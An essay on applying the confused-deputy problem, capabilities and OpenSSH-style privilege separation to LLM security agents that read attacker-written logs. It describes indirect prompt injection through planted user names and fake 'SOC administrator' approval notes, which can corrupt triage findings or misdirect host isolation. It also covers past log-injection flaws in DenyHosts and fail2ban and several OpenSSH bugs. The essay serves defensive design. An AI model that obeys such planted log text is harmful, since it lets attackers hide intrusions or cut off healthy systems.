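# The confused deputy and privilege separation as precedents for security agents

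## Security agents that read what attackers write

The confused deputy and privilege separation are ideas from computer security that predate language models. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority at the prompting of someone who has less. The name comes from an incident with a compiler. Privilege separation means building software so that the part attackers can reach has few or no permissions and must ask another part to carry out anything privileged. Both ideas are relevant to security agents, which are programs built around a language model that help defend an organisation's computers. These agents read records of attacks that are partly written by the attackers, and some agents can cut machines off from the network or lock people out of their accounts.

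### What the agents do

Most of this work happens in a security operations centre, or SOC. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines the SOC as the focal point of an organisation's incident detection, analysis and response. Its analysts collect telemetry (logs, alerts and other records from monitored systems), separate real alerts from false alarms, investigate the real ones and respond. They can isolate a host, so that an intruder on it can't reach anything else, or disable an account whose password has leaked. Both actions interrupt somebody's work, and MITRE advises every SOC to obtain a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out its authority. MITRE also observes that most organisations generate more data than a SOC can process, and vendors now sell agents to take over much of the reading.

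One of these agents, Google's Triage and Investigation Agent, starts on its own by default five minutes after an alert. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it first looks at the alert's details and metadata, and stops there if the risk seems low. Otherwise it checks addresses, domains and file hashes against threat intelligence, searches other logs for context, reconstructs which process started which on the affected machine, and plans further searches from what it has found. After 60 seconds on average, it gives a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level and a written explanation. Its default inputs include login records from OpenSSH, the widely used remote-login program. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's own June 2026 count of more than five million alerts investigated.

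Microsoft has a similar product, the Security Alert Triage Agent, which is generally available for phishing reports and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. The identity alerts include password spraying, where an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts. For these alerts, the agent needs read access to security data and permission to manage alerts. It resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the incident open for a human analyst when it judges the threat to be real.

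Both products are investigation agents, which read telemetry and report findings but have no permission to change the machines and accounts they report on. Resolving an alert changes only the SOC's own records. A response agent holds credentials to change systems. *LogJack* (2026) describes such agents in cloud operations, where they read application logs to diagnose a fault and often have tools to run infrastructure commands based on what they read. Security vendors are also moving toward response agents. Microsoft (2026) announced agents that investigate incidents and "execute security workflows".

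An investigation agent can trigger a response without holding any credentials for it. Google's customers can place the triage agent inside a playbook, a prepared sequence of response steps, so that its verdict determines which branch runs. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives an example in which a true positive leads to a step such as isolating the host or blocking the user, a false positive with high confidence closes the alert, and a false positive with lower confidence goes to an analyst. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* promises that analysts keep absolute control of critical, high-impact actions. The two statements are compatible if control means deciding in advance how the branches run. But nobody reviews the individual case before a host is isolated unless the customer has added a manual step to that branch.

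### Which parts of a log the attacker writes

Much of the text in a log comes from outside, though the log looks like the defender's own record because the defender's machine wrote the file.

Apache's *Log Files* explains the Apache web server's log formats field by field. The server supplies the time, the status code and the size of the reply, and it takes the client's address from the connection, though this may be the address of a proxy. The client supplies the request line, which contains the URL. It also supplies the User-Agent field, which is supposed to identify the browser, and the Referer field, which is supposed to give the page the client came from. Administrators should not trust the user name in the log when the status code is 401, because the user has not yet proved who they are.

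Apache also warns that logs may contain text supplied by the client "without escaping". Escaping means rewriting characters that have a special function, such as quotation marks and control codes, so that a program reading the file cannot mistake them for part of the file's structure. Escaping still has occasional gaps, and Apache (2025) disclosed that in some configurations a client could insert escape characters into the logs while setting up an encrypted connection. Even perfect escaping would do little to protect a language model, because an instruction in ordinary English needs no special characters.

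The same holds beyond web servers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists URLs, user agents, web request bodies, DNS names (the names that machines look up to find one another), email headers and attempted user names as fields that an attacker can choose before the defender stores them. Attackers can also use application errors because, as *LogJack* points out, an application that fails on a user's input typically writes that input into the error message.

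A login service has to record failed attempts so that analysts can detect password guessing. Windows, for example, produces an event for every failed logon, as Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on* documents. Analysts also want to know which user name was tried, so an SSH server copies into its log a string typed by someone who has not authenticated.

A conventional log parser treats that string as data. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same input. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in the input makes the model follow an attacker's wishes instead of its operator's. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material that the model reads while doing its work. Pandey and Bhujang argue that logs are an unusually good channel for indirect injection, because the defender's own logging delivers whatever the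 attacker sends, whereas an attacker who poisons a web page has to wait for a victim to retrieve it. The request that carries the attack can also carry a note that presents the attack as harmless. In their tests, one kind of note posed as a remark from a SOC administrator that the entry was on an approved list. Such notes sometimes changed a model's verdicts, though far from always.

### Authority and least privilege

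The harm a successful injection can cause depends on what the deceived program can do. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) provides much of the vocabulary for this. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability, and a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. A program's authority, then, is the sum of the permissions it can use.

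The paper also contains the classic statement of least privilege, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a computer security course. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege.

Microsoft invokes the principle of least privilege for its triage agent and recommends giving it only the permissions its tasks require. An administrator can still run the agent under an existing user account, in which case it inherits all of that account's permissions. Microsoft therefore advises using a dedicated account with minimal permissions.

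Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to an agent that only reads, but harder to apply to one that isolates compromised machines. Nobody knows in advance which machine an intruder will take over, so the agent plausibly needs permission to isolate any of them. Least privilege limits what a program can do, but it doesn't determine which permitted actions the program will take after reading a misleading log.

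### WEB-7 and DC-1

Suppose an outside attacker keeps trying to log in to a company's public web server, WEB-7, under one user name after another. The server's login log records the time of each attempt, the address it came from, the user name exactly as typed, and the result. As Pandey and Bhujang assume, the attacker has no valid credentials, cannot reach the internal network or edit the log afterwards, and knows that a model reads the entries but cannot see the model's prompt. The attacker still controls the user-name field, which is long enough to hold a sentence.

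An investigation agent reads the log and writes a finding. A response agent receives the finding, and it can isolate any host in the company and disable any account. One of those hosts is DC-1, the domain controller, which is the server that keeps a Windows network's directory of accounts and checks people's credentials when they log in. It makes sense to let the response agent isolate DC-1, because an intruder who controls a domain controller can take over practically every account in the network, and the SOC would want the machine cut off within minutes. But if DC-1 is healthy, the defenders cause an outage by isolating it. Staff and services that rely on it can no longer log in normally unless a second domain controller takes over.

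The planted user name can do harm in two ways. It can cause a corrupted finding, which is a false conclusion that the investigation agent reaches under the attacker's influence. For example, the agent reports the login attempts on WEB-7 as benign, perhaps as a scheduled test, someone closes the alert, and the attack continues. The user name can also cause a misdirected action, which is a real privileged operation whose target or manner the attacker chose. If the response agent isolates DC-1, the company will notice almost at once, when people can no longer log in. A corrupted finding is harder to notice because an attack reported as benign looks like the many false alarms that a SOC closes every day.

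Suppose a single agent could both read the log and isolate hosts. One planted sentence could then be enough to isolate DC-1. The model would read the sentence and call the isolation tool on DC-1, and the network would carry out the call because the credential is genuine. Taking the credential away from the agent that reads the log blocks this path. The investigation agent then cannot isolate any host, whatever it concludes about DC-1.

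The corrupted finding requires no permission beyond the one the investigation agent uses to write true findings. Writing findings is the agent's whole job, so removing that permission would make it useless. Pandey and Bhujang isolated this problem by giving their model no tools and studying only what it wrote. They note that a false label or summary can still delay containment, stop an escalation or mislead a human analyst.

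The protection against misdirected action is also incomplete, because the response side acts on findings. If the planted text leads the investigation agent to conclude that the attack comes from DC-1, the response agent may isolate DC-1 based on that false finding. A playbook that goes directly from a true-positive verdict to host isolation has the same weakness. The attacker now has to get a claim into the finding and past any checks on the response side, which is harder than giving an order directly but still possible.

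Saltzer and Schroeder had a related principle, that a mechanism that takes two keys to unlock is more robust than one that takes a single key. If different parties hold the keys, no single deception is enough to open it. Separate investigation and response agents provide little of this protection if all the response agent's information about WEB-7 comes from the investigation agent, because an attacker who deceives the investigation agent then deceives both. A response agent that also consulted a record the attacker couldn't alter, such as a list of hosts that only a human may isolate, would come closer to holding a second key.

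Attackers have misdirected the actions of security tools before, without any model involved. DenyHosts watched SSH login logs and automatically blocked addresses with too many failed logins. INCIBE's *CVE-2006-6301* (2006), a public vulnerability record, describes how an attacker could log in under a crafted user name and make version 2.5 block hosts of the attacker's choice. In *Log injection*, the developer Daniel Cid, writing as dcid, later found that the same trick worked on the next version through a different log field, and that an attacker could use it to block every address at once. BlockHosts and fail2ban, two similar tools, had similar flaws. Each tool searched the log for a phrase that marks a failed login and accepted it anywhere, including inside text that the attacker had supplied.

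dcid proposed fixing DenyHosts by adding a single character to the end of a search pattern, so that it matched only log lines that ended as a genuine one would. Such a small fix is possible when a programmer can specify exactly what a genuine line looks like. An investigation agent has no such pattern to tighten, and it would be of little use if it had one, because it is meant to interpret entries that nobody anticipated. Besides improving parsing, designers of older systems tied each permission to a particular object, moved exposed code out of the privileged process, and reduced the amount of code that had to be correct. Which of these protections still work when the exposed component is a model?

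## Hardy's compiler and the confused deputy

### The overwritten billing file

The confused deputy got its name from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. When he wrote it, Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, which developed the KeyKOS operating system. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed, and a later version of the paper dates the events to about 1977.

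Tymshare's customers shared a compiler kept in a directory called SYSX. They ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name built into the compiler. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own home directory, in this case SYSX.

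SYSX also contained (SYSX)BILL, the file with Tymshare's billing information. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the home files license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, which was lost.

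Nothing in this sequence malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone later added the license. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Users gave it their own authority by running it, and the license gave it authority over SYSX. The compiler needed the user's authority to write debugging output and the license's authority to write statistics, but it asked the operating system to open files by name alone and could not specify which authority to use.

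The license was also broader than necessary, since the compiler needed only one file in SYSX. Least privilege would have protected the billing file, but Hardy points out that a simpler repair must also protect the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT. A user could have named it as the debugging file, and the compiler must have permission to write to it.

### Why the repairs failed

Hardy considers several checks that a programmer might add to the compiler. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want the output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL specifically, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.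 Each check would require the compiler to work out from a name what the user was allowed to do, which was the operating system's job.

Checking names is also unreliable, because the text of a name may not show which file it leads to. In *String processing errors*, sent to a mailing list about capabilities in April 2026, Karp passed on an example involving language models. A model supplies the path /data/../etc/passwd to a program that permits only files in /data. The path starts with /data, but the two dots mean "go up one directory", so the operating system opens the password file.

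Tymshare's engineers could also change the rule the operating system used to decide whether a program could open a file. They had been doing so for some time, but each clause that allowed a new kind of access created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had been working. The last time Hardy wrote the rule down, it had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

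They then added a system call, a request from a program to the operating system, that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. The compiler could now open the debugging file under the user's authority, and a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail because the user wasn't allowed to write to it. This fixed the incident, but Hardy objects that the fix didn't generalise. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs had kinds of authority that did not concern files. It was not obvious how to extend the call to these cases, and the changes spread through the system.

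### A reference that carries its own permission

Hardy's solution was to identify files by capabilities instead of names. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would permanently hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output file. The compiler would write each kind of output using the corresponding capability. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, so the compiler would not have to check anything. Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's summary of the idea, "don't separate designation from authority", where designation means specifying which object an operation acts on.

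Unix approximates this with file descriptors. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The operating system keeps the link between number and file, so a program can't reach another file by guessing a number. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, uses descriptors to rework the compiler case. A separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, under a convention such as "write debug output on fd 3".

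The launcher has to open the file with only the user's permissions. If the user types the name of the billing file, the attempt fails before the compiler is involved. The launcher uses the name with the user's authority, whereas at Tymshare the compiler received the name and had more authority than the user.

File descriptors are imperfect capabilities because they confer very broad rights, as Watson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Capsicum* (2010). Even a descriptor opened only for reading lets its holder change the file's permission settings. Capsicum, their extension to Unix, wraps a descriptor in a capability that allows only selected operations from a list of about 60. A program that receives a descriptor may still be able to open other files by their global names, so Capsicum also has a "capability mode" that prevents this.

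### Access lists and ambient authority

Most operating systems protect files with access control lists. Each list belongs to one file and records who may use it and how. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), dispute the common view that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. That view starts from the access matrix, a table that has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource. In simplified form, the matrix for Hardy's incident looks like this:

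| | Statistics file | Billing file | User's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler's license | write | write | none |
| User | none | none | write |

An access list stores a column of this table with the file, and a capability system stores a row with the subject. The information is the same, but the table doesn't show how a program makes a request. Under access lists, a program refers to a file by a name that is separate from the permission, so anyone can type (SYSX)BILL. In the systems that Miller and colleagues regard as true capability systems, the reference itself conveys the permission, so a program that may not use the billing file cannot refer to it.

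The table also doesn't show that the running compiler held the permissions in both rows at once. Miller and colleagues call authority "ambient" when a program uses it without selecting it. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Under ordinary Unix file permissions, a program likewise asks to open a file without presenting any particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

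Eliminating ambient authority makes it possible to avoid a confused deputy, but doesn't guarantee it. A program that holds several capabilities could try each one until an operation succeeded, and a user could then mislead it much as before. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for. That is easier when the capability arrives with the request, as it always does if designating an object requires handing over the authority to use it.

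### Revocation, confinement and cost

Miller and colleagues show that an owner can cut off access after giving a program a capability, though they accept that critics are literally right that the capability itself can't be taken back. Suppose a SOC manager wants to let an agent isolate WEB-7, but only during the next hour. She gives the agent a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the isolation service, rather than a direct reference to the service. She keeps a second reference that lets her switch the forwarder off. When she does so after an hour, the agent's reference stops working, and so does any copy it has passed to other programs. The method dates back to at least 1974.

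Another objection is that capabilities spread, because any holder can give a copy to someone else. Miller and colleagues trace much of this belief to an argument that W. E. Boebert published in 1984. He imagined a program with low security clearance that has permission to write to a low-security area and stores a copy of that permission there. A program with high clearance can read the area, so it obtains the permission and uses it to write secrets where the first program can read them.

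The attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Nearly all capability systems separate capabilities from data, and in most of them a program can give a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. If a designer starts a group of programs with no connection to the rest of the system, their authority stays within the group.

This answer does not automatically cover systems in which a capability is a string of bits, although Miller and colleagues note that some designers have solved the problem there too. The exception matters for language models because they read and write text. If an access token appears in a model's input, planted instructions may get the model to repeat it elsewhere. To prevent this, the software around the model would have to keep the real references and show the model only labels for them.

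Hardy and his colleagues expected capabilities to take up most of the system's storage, but their capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. Hardy was less optimistic about adding capabilities to a conventional system, which he thought sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Capsicum is evidence that such a mixture can still be worthwhile. Watson and colleagues used it to sandbox tcpdump, a network tool with a long record of security flaws, by changing about ten lines of code. A company that uses security agents will likely also have to decide whether to add capabilities to existing systems, since it will rarely replace the systems its agents operate.

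### When the evidence names the host

In the running example, the response agent is in the compiler's position. It has permission to isolate any host in the company, and it learns from text which host to isolate.

Current isolation tools are built in much the same way. Microsoft's *Isolate machine* documents a request that any program with the Machine.Isolate permission can send, putting the target's identifier in the web address. If the program uses a person's credentials, that person must also have access to the device through its device group. The documentation states no such condition for a program that acts under its own identity. The request must include a free-text comment, which might mention an alert. Elastic's *Isolate an endpoint* documents a request to which the caller can attach alert identifiers, which determine the cases where Elastic's software logs the action. Cortex XSOAR's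 *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* describes a playbook that accepts a device identifier, an IP address or a host name and isolates the machine. In all these tools, the name of the target can come from a different source than the permission.

Hardy's solution does not carry over directly, because it relies on the user having authority to hand over. Tymshare's customer was entitled to write to certain files, and a capability system would have required him to supply a capability for one of them. An attacker who types a user name into WEB-7's login screen has no authority to isolate any host. If the response agent accepted references only from whoever wrote its evidence, it would never isolate anything. Switching hats wouldn't help either, since the agent could not isolate a host under the attacker's authority.

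Yet the name of the host must come from the evidence, because the SOC collects telemetry to find out which machine an intruder has taken over. Designation and authority again have different sources, since the name comes from a log or a finding and the permission comes from the SOC.

DenyHosts and the other log-reading blockers had this problem too. The attack that blocked every address at once worked by inserting the word "all". *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts* (Cid, 2007) noted that it also bypassed the tools' white lists of addresses they were never supposed to block, because "all" covers the addresses on a white list without matching any of them. As with the path that began with /data, the tools checked the text but not what the operation would affect. A reply on the Full Disclosure mailing list called the software "simply fundamentally flawed", partly because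 even unprivileged local users can usually create log entries. Fail2ban needed another repair in 2013 because its rules for Apache logs let remote attackers block arbitrary addresses, according to a public vulnerability record (GCVE, 2013).

*Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025) describes a simpler case with the same structure. Alice keeps one file for each letter of the alphabet and records each word in the files for the letters it contains. Bob runs a service that tells her which files to update for a given word. If Bob is malicious, he names some other file of Alice's, and she overwrites it using her own permissions, so Bob doesn't need permission to write to anything.

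Other members of the mailing list disagreed about what to call this. Gernot Heiser argued that Bob was a malicious trustee, because Alice had in effect trusted him with all her data. Mike Stay at first saw a failure to check Bob's answers, but later agreed that Alice was a confused deputy. Whether prompt injection is a confused deputy problem is a separate dispute, but Karp's remedy is useful either way. Alice gives Bob a capability for each of the word files, and he has to answer with one of those capabilities, so he can damage only those files. Stay pointed out that Bob can still choose the wrong one. Karp regarded wrong answers as a problem for the application, separate from access control. In a SOC, a wrong answer may mean that nobody stops an intrusion.

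### A reference to WEB-7

A SOC could apply Karp's remedy through its case system, the software in which analysts track each incident. When the failed logins on WEB-7 raise an alert, the case system opens a case and creates a reference to the machine that sent the log. It identifies the machine from the connection that delivered the log, for example by a certificate installed on WEB-7, and ignores any host names in the log's text. The response agent receives this reference and a tool that isolates "the host in this case". The tool has no field for a host name. A small program behind the tool holds the permission to isolate the host and fills in WEB-7's identifier.

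The planted user name can no longer get DC-1 isolated through this case. It may still lead the investigation agent to report that the attack comes from the domain controller, and the response agent may accept that finding. But the response agent has no reference to DC-1 and cannot create one from the string "DC-1". This protection works even if nobody notices that the user name contains an instruction.

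This protection works only if the agent has no other way to isolate a host. If the agent also has a general isolation tool that accepts host names, the attacker's text can steer it to that tool. Similarly, a Unix program outside capability mode can open a file by name instead of using the descriptor it received.

The agent could also have too many references. In *Confused deputy* (July 2026), Alan Karp asked whether anyone had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie replied that they are possible, because a deputy can keep its capabilities in a table and let a client choose among them. A response agent that works on every open case would have this problem if it chose a reference by reading a label in a finding. If DC-1 also had an open case, the planted text could point to it. Running a separate copy of the agent for each case avoids the problem.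 Miller and colleagues observe that capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own permissions, whereas access lists usually assign permissions to an account that many copies share.

In the same discussion, Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, summarised the paper as arguing that a deputy is safe from this attack if it designates objects only by capabilities. He added that this condition is so strict that many normal deputies don't meet it, although most of them are not vulnerable in practice.

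An agent that meets the condition still has to decide what to do about WEB-7. The attacker's text can make a real intrusion look like a scheduled test, so the agent leaves the server connected. It can also make failed password guesses look like a successful break-in, so the agent isolates a healthy server and takes the company's public website offline. The reference permits either outcome, because it authorises the agent to isolate WEB-7 but doesn't determine whether the agent should.

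*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves a formal version of this limitation. It defines a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for each protected memory location that an attacker wants to overwrite, the attacker either can't influence the final value or could have written that value directly. In the compiler case, the attack requires the attacker to supply a reference to the protected location, and capabilities prevent it because the attacker can't obtain that reference.

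Capabilities do not prevent the attack when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one example, a privileged program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker can set. The attacker does not choose the location but does choose which number is written there. The response agent's decision about WEB-7 has the same form, with "isolate" and "leave connected" in place of the two numbers.

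Rajani and colleagues also find that, for capabilities alone to be enough, privileged code must never hold a reference to a protected location that the attacker can't write to directly, unless that code is explicitly exempted. They acknowledge that this restriction makes their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. It would make a response agent equally useless, because the agent's purpose is to do things that attackers are not permitted to do.

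They propose tracking provenance instead, by labeling each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and preventing values with untrusted labels from affecting protected locations. (CaMeL, a recent design for language-model agents, attaches similar labels, called capabilities, to data.) Applying this rule strictly to WEB-7 would block every isolation based on the login log, because the attacker wrote part of the log.

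Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark code as "endorsed", meaning that it accepts outside influence on purpose. In their example, users of Hardy's compiler legitimately influence their bills by submitting longer or shorter programs, and the compiler should allow this as long as it writes only proper billing amounts. A SOC could similarly accept that a login log may lead to the isolation of a public web server. Someone still has to decide how much influence is acceptable, and Rajani and colleagues' formal definition exempts endorsed code from the test.

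The case system also has to handle intruders who move between machines. If an attacker gets from WEB-7 to DC-1, the SOC needs to isolate DC-1 quickly, but the agent on the WEB-7 case has no reference to it. If the case system issued one whenever the agent asked for DC-1 by name, the planted user name would work again with one extra step. The case system could instead wait for an alert from DC-1's own telemetry. But if WEB-7 checks passwords against the company's central directory, DC-1 may log the same failed logins, including the text in the user-name field. A careless detection rule would then open a case on DC-1 and issue a reference to it, even though the attacker had only typed into WEB-7. Requiring a person to approve each new reference would catch this mistake, but it would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

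## OpenSSH's privileged monitor and unprivileged child

Capabilities can limit which hosts a response agent isolates, but the agent still reads text from the attacker while it holds permission to isolate those hosts. Login servers have also long handled untrusted input while holding powerful permissions. An SSH server accepts connections from anyone who can reach it, and on Unix it needs root privileges, which give unrestricted control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split OpenSSH's server so that the code that handles a stranger's data runs without root.

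The server needs root throughout a connection. It signs with the host key, a private key that proves the server's identity, each time the two sides renew their encryption keys. It also creates a pseudo-terminal, the device through which a remote user types commands, whenever a client requests one. Before the split, the same process also parsed everything the client sent, so an exploitable bug in it could give an attacker root. Putting the whole server in a sandbox would have helped little, because a sandbox has no information about whether a user has logged in and so has to allow everything a logged-in user might need.

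### One login to WEB-7

Suppose WEB-7 runs the 2003 design and an administrator connects to it. The server's main process listens for connections and forks, or copies itself, for each new one. The copy keeps root privileges and becomes the monitor. It creates a socket pair, a private two-way channel, and forks again. The new process inherits one end of the channel and becomes the unprivileged child, which the paper calls the "slave".

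The child then gives up its access before it starts reading from the network. It changes the root of its file system to an empty directory where it can't create files, so it can't reach any file by name. It also changes its user ID and group ID to ones that nothing else on the machine uses. Unix prevents it from controlling other users' processes or interfering with another connection's child.

From then on, the child decrypts and parses whatever the client sends. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a short message containing a length, a number for the type of request, and the data. Provos and colleagues distinguish three types of request by what the child gets back:

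- An informational request returns an answer, such as whether a password is correct.
- A capability request returns an open file descriptor, like the one the launcher passed to the compiler in the reworked version of Hardy's case.
- A change-of-identity request gives the connection the user's own permissions after login.

The login begins with a key exchange, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The child needs mathematical parameters from a file it can't open, so the monitor reads the file and returns suitable values. The server must also prove that it is WEB-7, so the child sends the monitor a hash (a short digest) of everything the two sides have exchanged. The monitor signs the hash with the host key and returns the signature.

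The child never receives the key itself. If it did, an attacker who took over one child could copy the key and impersonate WEB-7 for as long as the company kept using it. A signature, by contrast, is valid only for the hash it covers. A compromised child could presumably still get a hash of the attacker's choice signed, because the monitor takes no part in the exchange and has little to compare the hash with. However, the monitor accepts this request only once before login. The developers are still adding limits of this kind. In version 10.5, OpenSSH (2026) restricted each host key to one signature when a client asks the server to prove that it holds its keys.

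Next, the administrator's client sends a user name. The child forwards it to the monitor, which looks it up in the password database, stores it and reports whether it is valid. The attacker's planted user name, a whole sentence, would take the same route. The monitor would find no account with that name, so every login attempt under it would fail. The sentence is harmless here because the monitor only compares it with other names, but it becomes dangerous later, when a model reads it in the log.

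The child then sends the password, and the monitor checks it against the database. For challenge-based logins, the monitor stores the challenge it created and checks the response against it. In both cases, the monitor alone determines the result and sends it to the child.

If the password is correct, the connection needs the administrator's permissions. Unix has no portable way for a process without root to change its identity, so the child packages its state, including encryption keys, counters and compression data, and exits. The monitor forks a new process, which switches to the administrator's user ID and unpacks the state. The monitor doesn't unpack the state itself, so corrupted data can't harm it. The monitor then opens a pseudo-terminal and passes its descriptor to the new child, which gains access to that terminal but no general right to open devices.

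The monitor is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states and accepts different requests in each:

| Stage of the login | Requests the monitor accepts |
|---|---|
| Key exchange | Return parameters (once); sign the exchange (once) |
| Key exchange finished | Look up the user name (once) |
| User name validated | Check a password; check whether a public key is acceptable; verify a signature made with it |
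| Logged in | Return parameters and sign when keys are renewed; open or close a pseudo-terminal |

A compromised child can't bypass authentication by reporting that the login succeeded, because the monitor determines whether it did. If the child sends a request that is invalid at the current stage, the monitor exits and the connection ends.

### What the split achieved

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of source code that run with and without privileges, including third-party libraries. They found that 67.7 percent of about 26,000 lines run without privileges. About three quarters of OpenSSH's own code runs without privileges, and the monitor has only 900 lines. Adding privilege separation meant changing about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and writing about 3,000 new ones.

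Privilege separation also barely slowed OpenSSH, because the channel between monitor and child never carries large amounts of data. On a 1.13 GHz laptop, a login with compression took an average of 0.777 seconds with the split and 0.775 without it. Transferring a 10 MB file took 4.243 seconds with the split and 4.229 without it. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

Provos and colleagues estimate from the line count that two thirds of new programming errors would not give an attacker extra privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope analysis and say it assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. That assumption may not hold, because code that decompresses network data could easily have more errors per line than code that looks up a name. The count also gives no extra weight to the monitor's 900 lines, although they receive messages directly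 from a process that the attacker may control.

Their review of known bugs is better evidence. It covers an integer overflow in a function meant to detect attacks, an off-by-one error in the code for channels, and a memory error in the zlib compression library, which no audit of OpenSSH's source could have found. Each could have given an attacker root access. In the split server, the faulty code runs either with no privileges or, after login, with only the user's privileges. The same was true of two other bugs, in Kerberos ticket handling and challenge-response authentication. Some of the bugs were unknown when the developers implemented the split, so the design can't have been tailored to those. *README.privsep* (Steves, 2002) announced that privilege separation was on by default.

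An attacker who takes over the child still controls a process on WEB-7. Provos and colleagues acknowledge that this process can open network connections and use up memory and processor time. Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, later criticised least privilege because limiting the damage from a security hole doesn't remove the hole.

### Flaws in the privileged part

In 2015, Moritz Jodeit found a way for a compromised child to log in as another user. Blue Frost Security's *OpenSSH PAM Privilege Separation Vulnerabilities* (2015) explains the flaw, which affected servers that used PAM, a system of interchangeable login modules. As in the 2003 design, the monitor looked up the user name and stored it with the matching account record. But when PAM authentication began, the child sent the user name again, and the monitor replaced the stored name without checking that the two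 matched.

The monitor then checked the password using the name, but used the account record to decide whom to log in. An attacker in control of the child could therefore ask about root first, so that the monitor stored root's account record, and then send the name of an ordinary account whose password the attacker had. The password check would succeed, and the monitor would log the attacker in as root.

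Ubuntu (2015) lists the flaw as CVE-2015-6563. OpenSSH 7.0 fixed it a day after Jodeit's report. According to the release notes (OpenSSH, 2015), an attacker needed valid credentials as well as a compromised child, and only the portable version, for systems other than OpenBSD, had the flaw. Privilege separation had still failed at its main purpose, because an attacker who controlled the child could gain root access.

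Jodeit found a related flaw. The child could send a request that made the monitor release a block of memory, then send more requests that used it. He considered whether an attacker could use this to make the monitor send its authentication questions to the child, which would approve any user. But the child had to release the memory with the only type of PAM request that could complete a login, and the monitor accepted that request only once. Blue Frost Security found no way around this, so the limits on requests apparently kept attackers from using an error in the monitor itself to bypass authentication.

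The mechanism for carrying compression data from one process to the next relied on memory shared by the monitor and the child, which also turned out to be a weakness. OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2016-10012* (2017) describes a bounds check in the shared-memory manager that some compilers could leave out. In versions before 7.4, the missing check might have let someone with access to the sandboxed child gain privileges.

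The most serious of these flaws didn't require a compromised child. If a client fails to log in within a time limit, 120 seconds by default, a timer interrupts the server to run a handler. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) found that this handler could write a log message using functions that are unsafe to call in the middle of another operation. An interruption at the wrong moment could leave the server's memory inconsistent, which an attacker could exploit to run code as root without logging in. The interrupted code belonged to the privileged part of the server, which had no sandbox.

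This flaw, CVE-2024-6387, was a regression of one Mark Dowd reported in 2006. A change to the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed the line that had prevented it. According to the notes for version 9.8 (OpenSSH, 2024), an attack on a 32-bit Linux system under lab conditions took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections. Qualys called OpenSSH's implementation otherwise "near-flawless".

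All four flaws were in the privileged code or at its boundary. That doesn't show that most errors are there, because after the split an error in the child's code gives an attacker much less, so the serious flaws that remain tend to be on the privileged side. The four flaws do show how much depends on the privileged code being correct. The 2015 flaw is the closest to the problem of security agents, because every message the child sent was of a permitted type and arrived at a permitted time. The monitor's error was to accept the child's version of a fact that the monitor had already established.

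### The current processes

OpenSSH 9.8 divided the server further by using separate programs to listen for connections (sshd) and to handle each one (sshd-session). The listener no longer needs to support the SSH protocol, so it can be much smaller. The fix for the 2024 race also moved the unsafe logging into the listener, where it no longer interrupts other code. The same release removed the option to turn off privilege separation.

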